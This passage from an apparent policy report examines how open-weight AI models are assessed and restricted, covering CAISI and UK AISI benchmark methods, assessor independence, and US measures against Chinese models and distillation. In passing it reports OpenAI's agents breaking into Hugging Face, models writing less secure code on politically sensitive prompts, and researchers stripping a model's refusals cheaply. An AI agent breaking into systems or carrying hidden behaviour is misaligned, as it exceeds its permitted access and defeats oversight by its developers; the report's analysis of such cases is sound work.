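It then combined nine benchmarks into one estimate, borrowing a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

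p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescaled the ability scores so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260, which gives it about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was only two months old.

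Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the difference to three tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of a hacking benchmark and estimated the rest. It wrote another test, PortBench, itself and kept it private. On the third, the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, its scores differed from those on the public leaderboard. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and hacking and reasoning had one test each. If it applied those weights to the nine tests, the three disputed ones made up half of V4 Pro's result. Brand and Lambert noted that the gap on Epoch AI's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since early 2025. But they thought both indexes gave an incomplete picture, because both test models in simple standard set-ups instead of the harnesses the models were trained in.

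The choice of tests therefore mattered far more than the statistical error. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, so accepting DeepSeek's account of V4 Pro would raise V4 Pro's score by about 200 points, seven times the stated margin of 28. If a law set its threshold at 900, V4 Pro would be legal to publish by CAISI's tests and illegal by DeepSeek's, even if neither had cheated, so whoever picks the tests has some of the power that the assessor was meant to take from the regulator.

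An assessor can also change a test between models. CAISI expanded its censorship questions before evaluating another Chinese open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and warned readers not to compare the new scores with DeepSeek's. If CAISI revised a hazard test in the same way, it would have to retest the reference model. Otherwise, developers could not tell whether a higher score meant a more dangerous model or easier questions.

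### The UK's cyber tests

AISI's July 2026 study was narrower and less disputed. It used 70 tasks that each test one hacking skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

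In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The paper also covers longer tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated company network. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months before it.

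AISI treated the network tests as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. The networks had no active defenders. AISI also had not tuned its set-up for the open models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

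On 8 July, CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability using different tests, with Opus 4.6 again the closest match (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The agreement makes a simple error by either institute unlikely. It is weaker evidence that any assumptions they share are right, since the two work closely and later tested Kimi K3 together. They found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models.

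Neither institute said whether an open model was too dangerous to publish. Defenders can use a gap of four to seven months to estimate how long they have to prepare, but the gap doesn't measure how dangerous the leading models are. Conditional openness requires assessors to judge whether a model exceeds a fixed level of danger, and open-source advocates have little experience of how these institutes would make that judgment.

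AISI's expert tasks could be used to set the danger threshold. For example, a law might cover any model that solves half of them. But there are only eight, so one lucky success could decide whether a company may publish its main product. A fair threshold would need many more expert tasks and a rule for borderline scores.

### Money, staff and methods

METR's donors include funds run by Longview Philanthropy and people who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both also support organisations that campaign or do research on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*. Assessors and safety groups also share staff. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2025 post on when open releases become harmful, works for the safety research group Redwood Research and joined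 a METR investigation as a contractor.

These ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't show which way an assessor would lean. Greenblatt would tolerate more dangerous open models than many safety advocates would. Epoch AI's index puts open models closer to the frontier than CAISI's does, despite Epoch's money from safety donors. That result could still suit a funder worried about open models, because a small gap makes them look more dangerous as well as more competitive. Open-source advocates therefore can't detect bias just by asking whether a result makes their models look good.

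It would also be hard to find an assessor of catastrophic risk whose donors didn't care about catastrophic risk. Barnes says METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff, which makes it expensive to run. If safety donors withdrew, the obvious replacements would be governments and the AI companies.

The closed companies already influence how others measure AI. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used for DeepSeek's V4 Pro came from OpenAI, though they don't appear to have hurt DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 74% on one of them, a test of scientific reasoning, while Opus 4.6 scored 72%. V4 Pro fell furthest behind on tests that CAISI or an independent foundation had run. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods for the least understood risks with the firms it measures. Khan thinks the government could instead get the access and talent it needs itself,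 and that with only about five frontier companies to examine, it might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

Assessors keep some benchmarks secret because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI described PortBench as "uncontaminated" for this reason. Secrecy has become less of a problem for CAISI's capability tests, since the GLM-5.2 assessment labels eight of nine as public. But its safeguard tests, including those on biology and resistance to hijacking, are private, so developers who dispute a low mark for biological safety can't rerun the test.

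Safeguard tests are also the least informative tests for open models. CAISI notes that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can bypass its safeguards, and CAISI calls its test results a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. When it measured the closed models' abilities, it switched off their external safeguards, but it did not test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. An assessor would have to do that to find out whether an open model crosses a danger threshold, because attackers can remove those refusals.

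Small developers also worry about cost, which Khan's criticism of OpenAI's plan called a "tollbooth." The computing is cheap. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, about $46 per 100 million tokens, five full attempts at all 70 tasks would cost about $400. Writing good tasks and paying experts to interpret the results costs far more, as does auditing a company's internal controls. A small open developer could avoid most of these costs if a government body did the testing, because the developer would only have to hand over the weights.

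### OpenAI and METR

An assessor's access can depend on a company's goodwill, which became a public issue in October 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days in OpenAI's offices, focusing on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text noted.

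On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

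OpenAI denied this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and notes that the company gave no more specific reason. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also answered the researchers in an internal memo. Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak shared something he had no right to share or OpenAI punished ordinary candour. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged it to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

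The dispute involved no open model, but it affects how open models are compared with closed ones. An assessor can download an open model and look for its faults without asking anyone. METR needs employees to speak freely if it is to learn about a closed company's worst incidents. If they say less, the published record will include a larger share of open models' faults than of closed models', and a regulator relying on it will overestimate how much danger openness adds.

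METR published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure at one of the richest AI companies. That is some evidence against the suspicion that METR works for the closed labs.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would require each covered developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial stake in the developer. It would have access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and would say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. Such a rule would have given METR firmer rights at OpenAI, though it would not by itself have settled whether Korbak was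 entitled to share what he shared.

The framework lets developers choose their evaluators, and Anthropic recognises that companies may look for a lenient one. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also proposes that a government or a shared industry fund should pay evaluators. Evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment, and might have to wait before taking a job at an AI company.

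Almost all of these safeguards protect the public from evaluators who are too close to developers. Open-source advocates also fear evaluators who are too close to safety campaigners, and random assignment won't help them if most qualified evaluators have ties to those campaigners. If four of the five evaluators on a fund's list rely on the same safety donors, a random draw would pick one of those four 80% of the time. A law requiring evaluators to name their donors, and any campaigns for or against open weights that those donors support, would help more. An open developer could then object to a particular evaluator before the test.

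Pooled funding would move the cost of testing away from small developers. But the largest closed companies would presumably contribute most of the money, so open-source advocates would want a say in who spends it.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body for advanced AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The body would develop tests with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, and the results would help define which models counted as frontier models. Companies would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the scheme could quickly become law once the tests were shown to work, Import AI reports.

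A self-regulatory body would put some distance between the tests and a politician like Lutnick, and it could publish its methods, unlike the officials behind the federal government's classified cyber benchmark. But it would do little to reduce the influence of closed companies and could increase it. The regulated firms would be part of the regulator, and the firms with the most expertise in testing frontier models are mostly closed. Google publishes the open Gemma models but keeps its strongest models closed, so it has interests on both sides.

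FINRA offers a partial remedy by reserving board seats for small firms as well as large ones. An AI body could reserve seats for developers of open models and for the companies and universities that depend on them. Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, would still be hard to include, so an American body might have to judge them without their input.

### Public tests

Publishing the tests would address several complaints, and it works best for open models. Anyone who doubted CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 could download the weights and rerun the public benchmarks, with a better harness if they had one, which nobody could do for an unreleased closed model. If a law also let the developer submit its own set-up, an official couldn't skew the score simply by choosing a bad one. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests and found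 that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Publishing a test spoils it for later models, because developers can train on it. An assessor could publish its questions only after giving its verdict, then write new ones for the next round. It would need to run the old reference model on each new set. This could work for hacking, where many of the software flaws used in tests are already public. Detailed questions about making pathogens can't be published, so a developer who failed a biology test would need a second assessor with clearance to repeat the test.

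| Reason for distrust | Most useful remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI answers to the commerce secretary | A standards body outside the department | Federal agencies would still supervise it |
| Assessors share funders and staff with safety groups | Disclosure that covers campaign groups as well as developers | Few qualified people come from elsewhere |
| Assessors develop methods with closed companies | Public tests and seats for open developers | Closed companies still know the most |
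| Benchmarks are secret | Releasing questions after each verdict | Biology questions must stay secret |
| Small developers can't afford the process | Testing by government or a common fund | Large companies may control the fund |

For hacking, public tests would probably build more trust than changing who pays the assessor, because a biased result would be easy to expose. For biology, open-source advocates would have to trust somebody, so the rules about who funds and appoints the assessor matter much more.

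### What open-source advocates have asked for

Brand and Lambert come closest to stating conditions for trusting an assessor. They want comparisons, whoever runs them, to use each model's preferred harness and prompts written for that model. They disagree about what better tests would find, since Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does. Hartford wants reproducible benchmarks and the same scrutiny for American models, but names no assessor he would accept. His essay suggests he objects less to testing than to a government presenting industrial policy as security research.

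Some companies that build open models have gone further. Z.AI helped write a framework under which a developer would hold back a model that tested as too dangerous. Reflection AI asked for exemptions based on capability, which somebody would have to measure. But companies that need government goodwill may accept an assessor that independent developers would reject. Without a survey of those developers, it is hard to know how many share Hartford's view.

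An assessor could earn more trust by publishing a verdict that its own side disliked. If CAISI tested a Chinese open model that the commerce secretary wanted to restrict and publicly reported that the model fell below a stated danger threshold, open-source advocates would have a reason to believe its next verdict, even one that went against them.

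## From misuse to competition with China as the reason for restriction

If CAISI published a finding that a Chinese open model was far below the danger threshold, the finding would counter only the argument that the model should be restricted because it is dangerous. Most of the restrictions American officials have placed on open models have other grounds, chiefly that the developer is Chinese.

### Misuse, 2023 and 2024

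Early arguments for restricting open weights focused on criminals and terrorists. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta about the fraud, malware and harassment the model might enable. In July Amodei told their Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out a large biological attack.

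That October, Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues tested the fear of biological misuse on Llama 2 by asking participants to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Participants used the ordinary model and a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The ordinary model mostly refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information. But the study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure marginal risk. RAND, a research organisation, made that comparison and reported in January 2024 that attack plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made with only the internet.

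President Biden's October 2023 order had asked for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence about the models, judge it against agreed benchmarks, and act only if the evidence called for it. This was close to an official policy of conditional openness, but nobody had set the threshold. NTIA also noted that open American models could help rival states, while restricting them could weaken American influence abroad.

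Some members of Congress were already thinking more about China. In May 2024 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, co-sponsored a bill to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. The bill defined those systems partly by their usefulness for weapons of mass destruction and hacking, so it addressed both misuse and competition with China eight months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

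### DeepSeek and distillation

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

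Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Even the US agencies that later accused Chinese firms recognised distillation as a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected to firms using disguised accounts to distil other companies' models on a large scale.

Distillation doesn't depend on open weights. The company being copied usually keeps its weights private, and the copier could do the same. Forbidding the copier to publish its weights wouldn't prevent the copying, but it would stop the copy from competing with the original as a nearly free alternative.

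Governments at first responded mainly to DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to servers in China. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices within weeks, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed the same for federal devices. Hawley introduced a much broader bill to cut off trade with China in AI technology. In March OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its close partners ban Chinese models that threatened privacy and security.

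### What officials did in 2026, and what they discussed

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to distil their models. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It linked distillation to misuse by arguing that models copied this way would probably lose the original's safeguards. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, cited all three disclosures in Senate testimony in April. She also said the American companies' own success in preventing misuse was mixed, because stricter controls make their products harder to use.

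The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing China-based actors of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios thought the copied abilities might not last, because American companies would get better at detecting the extraction.

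The complaint became more urgent in July, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the administration had not yet worked out those standards. Bessent also said the United States could impose sanctions over model theft, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026).

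On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory did not forbid anyone to use the resulting models.

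The table separates measures that took effect from warnings and proposals.

| Date | Measure | Main stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce put Zhipu, now better known as Z.AI, on the Entity List | Help to China's military | In force |
| Early 2025 | Some states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices | Data reaching China | In force |
| April 2026 | Kratsios memo | Distillation | Warning |
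| July 2026 | Officials raised sanctions and limits on companies' use of Chinese models | Theft and unequal standards | Discussed |
| September 2026 | Joint advisory on six companies | Distillation | Warning |
| 1 October 2026 | China FIREWALL Act, barring federal use of some foreign models | Developer's origin | Introduced in the House |
| October 2026 | Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies made public | Data reaching China | In force |
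| Autumn 2026 | Defence bill section barring Pentagon use of ten Chinese developers' models | Developer's origin | Not law by mid-October |
| November 2026 | Commerce rule on remote access to American AI technology | Foreign access to American technology | Issued |
| 20 November 2026 | House chairmen's 12 recommendations | Dependence, theft and security | Proposals |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation or broadly banned Chinese open models from the American market. On 21 October, however, China's commerce ministry protested against recent American sanctions over the "theft of trade secrets", without naming the companies (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, Beijing Review, 2026).

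The DeepSeek order went furthest. It tells 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove them from their systems, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). There was no public sign that any agency had been using them. The order's cover gives a release date of 24 July, but the Department of Homeland Security filed the notice 87 days later, on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The July date is a week before the date on the White House framework that exempted open models from review. Officials had promised only that nothing in the framework would restrict released open models, so the promise did not cover a separate order under supply-chain rules.

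Officials cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that China could obtain sensitive data (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, 2026). These are good reasons to avoid the app, but they apply much less to a downloaded model, which an agency can run on its own computers without a connection to China. Officials could still worry about behaviour hidden in the weights. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

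### The House chairmen's report

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published their report on 20 November. They compared Chinese open models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen feared that a model would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

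The uses in their examples are ordinary. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot. DoorDash used 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. The portions of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contained no accusation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

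Four of the chairmen's five findings concern how widely Americans use these models, why they are popular, how Chinese companies trained them and how Beijing uses them to create dependence. Only the fifth covers dangerous capability, along with security flaws. The chairmen had strong evidence of dangerous capability. An American developer had reported in September that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Researchers reduced the Z.AI model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

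The chairmen recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for the federal ban. They also wanted a programme to build American open-weight models. The top American open-weight model had placed tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese models. Their complaint was therefore about who makes the open models Americans use, and they wanted more American ones.

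### Did the same people change their reasons?

Anthropic has the longest record of raising both misuse and competition with China. In his July 2023 testimony, Amodei warned of biological attacks, and his first recommendation was to protect the supply chain for advanced chips so that the United States kept its lead. In early 2025 he argued for tighter chip controls in response to DeepSeek, and separately said that R1 had done worse than any model Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous biological information. His July 2026 statement on open models again asked for chip controls and safety tests. Its demand for action against distillation was newer, but it fitted his older aim of keeping China behind. He rejected a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. The ban would have gained Anthropic customers, so his position is hard to explain if he had simply replaced misuse with China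 as an excuse for restriction.

OpenAI moved in the other direction. In 2025 it had suggested bans on some Chinese models, but in July 2026 its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness", and the company later signed the industry letter against restricting open weights. It still warned about distillation and wanted a national framework. In the meantime it had also released an open model of its own, so restrictions on open weights could hurt it.

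Hawley is the clearest case of a politician who first worried about misuse and later sought restrictions because of China. He remained concerned about misuse, and in September 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed that the government evaluate advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

Most of the people behind the restrictions and bills came from outside the AI safety movement. Gottheimer had never been a prominent advocate of biological or cyber thresholds. His 2025 bill covered one company's app on federal devices. The 2026 China FIREWALL Act, which he introduced with Nick LaLota, covers AI models from any "foreign entity of concern" and software that relies on them. Greer and Bessent based their arguments on theft and fair standards. These concerns did not come from the safety movement and would probably have existed without it.

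People can also accept the complaint about distillation without wanting restrictions. Sacks accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, but in 2026 he warned, as Lambert had, that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture. Dean Ball had helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which encouraged open models, and by July 2026 he worked for OpenAI. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, he made a different argument, that open weights discourage investment in better models and could end with the state supplying AI. The essay disputes both claims.

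The record therefore gives little support to the suspicion that safety advocates cited misuse as a pretext and dropped it when China became a better argument. It gives more support to the fear that officials with other aims will use what safety advocates produce. Anthropic's account of distillation came before the government's memo and advisory, and the House chairmen used a developer's measurement of hacking ability in a report mostly about dependence. Safety advocates' evidence made those recommendations easier to defend, though the advocates did not write them.

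### What a promise about danger leaves open

Suppose Alibaba publishes a small model that translates restaurant menus, and every assessor agrees that it cannot help anyone hack a computer or make a pathogen. Under conditional openness, nobody should restrict it, but section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using it because Alibaba is one of the ten developers named. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) treats the Senate text as the version the Armed Services Committee passed, so the final law could differ.

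If an American startup fine-tuned the menu model to read army supply lists, it could not sell the result to the Pentagon either. The section also covers "derivative models", meaning those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. Zhou explains that this includes models made by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The restriction would apply even if the startup's model scored zero on every hazard test.

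A rule against distilled models would cause a similar problem. Two models could have identical abilities, one trained on licensed data and the other on answers copied from Claude. A danger threshold would treat them alike, while a penalty for distillation would apply only to the second. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which model was distilled. Some advocates of open models told Axios they feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on models developed independently.

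Anthropic's own offer has this tension. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The two positions are compatible if the crackdown stops fraudulent accounts and punishes the companies behind them, but not if it extends to people who later download a harmless model. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising to oppose restrictions on using any model below the danger threshold, however its developer trained it. An advocate who promised only not to lower the threshold could keep that promise while supporting every measure in the table.

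Developers lose less from a government purchasing rule than from a ban on publication, because a startup that loses federal customers can still sell to everyone else. But experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the DeepSeek order to influence software and cloud companies too. A company that sells the same product to agencies and private customers may find it simpler to use one approved model for both.

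### Testing for a pretext

A stated reason is a pretext if the people who give it would keep the restriction without it. Beijing calls national security a pretext, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* for the state-run Global Times, and open-source advocates say the same about safety. One way to test these accusations is to remove each reason in turn and ask whether the measure would still make sense. The answers below are judgements based on whom each measure covers.

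| Measure | If the models were harmless | If nobody had distilled | If the developers were American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing, as Amodei proposed | Falls | Survives | Survives |
| June 2026 export controls on Mythos and Fable | Probably falls | Survives | Survives; the developer was American |
| Sanctions for distillation, discussed in July | Survives | Falls | Probably falls |
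| DeepSeek removal order | Survives | Survives | Falls |
| House chairmen's proposed federal bar | Survives | Survives | Falls |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Survives | Survives | Falls |

Only the first two depend on danger, and the open-weight exemption kept Washington's own review programme from covering Chinese open models at all. Hacking ability doesn't explain the DeepSeek order either, since both CAISI and the UK institute had found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But officials had not used hacking ability to justify the order and said openly that they were worried about China, so the order's survival in the first column doesn't show that they were hiding anything.

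The chairmen are more open to criticism because they cited hacking. That evidence makes their report more alarming, but their proposed bar depends on a model's origin and would cover Z.AI's newest model even if it could not hack at all. An American open model with the same hacking skill would be just as useful to a criminal. Yet the chairmen recommended building competitive American open models, and the main recommendations listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) do not make safety tests a condition for using those models in government.

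Events have also partly tested the argument that restriction is needed to stop distillation. In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to step in. A month later the chairmen still proposed the bar. They could reply that other American companies have weaker defences, and that Chinese companies already have what they extracted. Even so, a restriction meant to stop distillation ought to loosen as distillation gets harder, and developers could fairly ask for it to include a provision to that effect.

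The test has a weakness, because a restriction with two sincere reasons would survive the loss of either one. A government can worry both that a model helps hackers and that its maker answers to Beijing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised both kinds of concern in a 2026 report, available in Chinese translation through Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). It noted that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, and that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones and were creating dependence. It recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, which would at least give the public evidence about individual models.

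Outsiders can learn more about an advocate's motives from cases where concern about danger and concern about competition with China support different policies. Someone whose real concern is danger should accept a harmless Chinese model and want a dangerous American one tested. Amodei's July position meets both conditions, though he has not yet had to respond to a harmless model that its developer plainly distilled from Claude. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) likewise argues that governments should handle the risk from Chinese models as they would the risk from any other model, through mandatory testing. Testing would do little for the officials most concerned about dependence, because a safe Chinese model creates as much dependence as a dangerous one.

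### What export controls can reach

Export controls stop a product from leaving the country or reaching a named buyer, but once a model's weights are published, anyone in the world can download them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic was a chokepoint in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have switched off Kimi K3 this way, because its weights were already public.

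The Entity List also has less effect on a model than on a chip. Z.AI has been on it since January 2025, which limits what American companies may export to it, but Americans have kept downloading its GLM models, and CAISI has tested them. Penalties on payments would also miss many users. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the chairmen's report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one.

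A control on American open models would also require developers to check who each user was, which would end open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States, according to an essay in Just Security. Another Just Security essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push governments, universities and startups abroad towards Chinese models.

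Officials can still control chips, access to hosted models, and what federal agencies and contractors use. These powers reach law-abiding organisations, so they are a reasonable way to limit dependence on Chinese models, but they do very little to prevent misuse. An attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American purchasing ban would not have stopped the attacker from downloading it.

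## Whether conditional openness has changed critics' positions

Safety advocates make the conditional offer partly to win over people who distrust it. If the offer is working, some open-source advocates who used to reject any danger threshold should by now accept one.

### What would count as a change

A change of mind could show up in public statements, lobbying, support for a bill or release decisions. Public statements are weak evidence because a company can praise sensible safeguards without committing to anything. Lobbying shows more about what a company wants, but much of it happens in private. A company that endorses a bill may have to carry out the duties in it. Release decisions are the strongest evidence because a developer who weakens or withholds a model gives up customers.

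The evidence should also compare the same critic's position before and after the offer, on roughly the same question. A company that fought one bill and accepted a milder one may not have changed its mind. The offer must be a plausible cause of any change. Amodei published the clearest version on 27 July 2026, so anything a critic did before then can only be a response to older, vaguer versions.

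### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of the industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign. It had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. They opposed any ban on open weights and "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a published model and can hardly trace modified copies.

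The signatories accepted legal action on one subject, unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against these efforts, without sweeping limits on distillation as a technique. On safety they favoured benchmarking, red teaming (testers attacking a model to find its faults) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not mention a danger threshold or mandatory tests. The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, but they did not say what would make one timely.

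How far this is from Amodei's position depends on what "demonstrated" means. If a pre-release test can demonstrate a harm, the signatories could accept his proposal without contradicting themselves. If a harm counts as demonstrated only after someone is hurt, the protection would come after the weights had spread.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison had counted 235 signatories (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). A day later, Microsoft reported more than 270 (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). It has since closed the list.

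The final text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is almost identical to the first version, so Google and OpenAI did not get safety concessions for joining. The additions to the list include EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. None of the six Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation are on the list, although they make many of the best open models.

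Most of this is weak evidence of the effect of Amodei's offer, because the letter came first. The organisations that signed after 27 July could have read his post and still preferred a text without a threshold. But Willison thought the letter was clearly an argument against a ban, and a company could sign it for that reason without having a view on testing.

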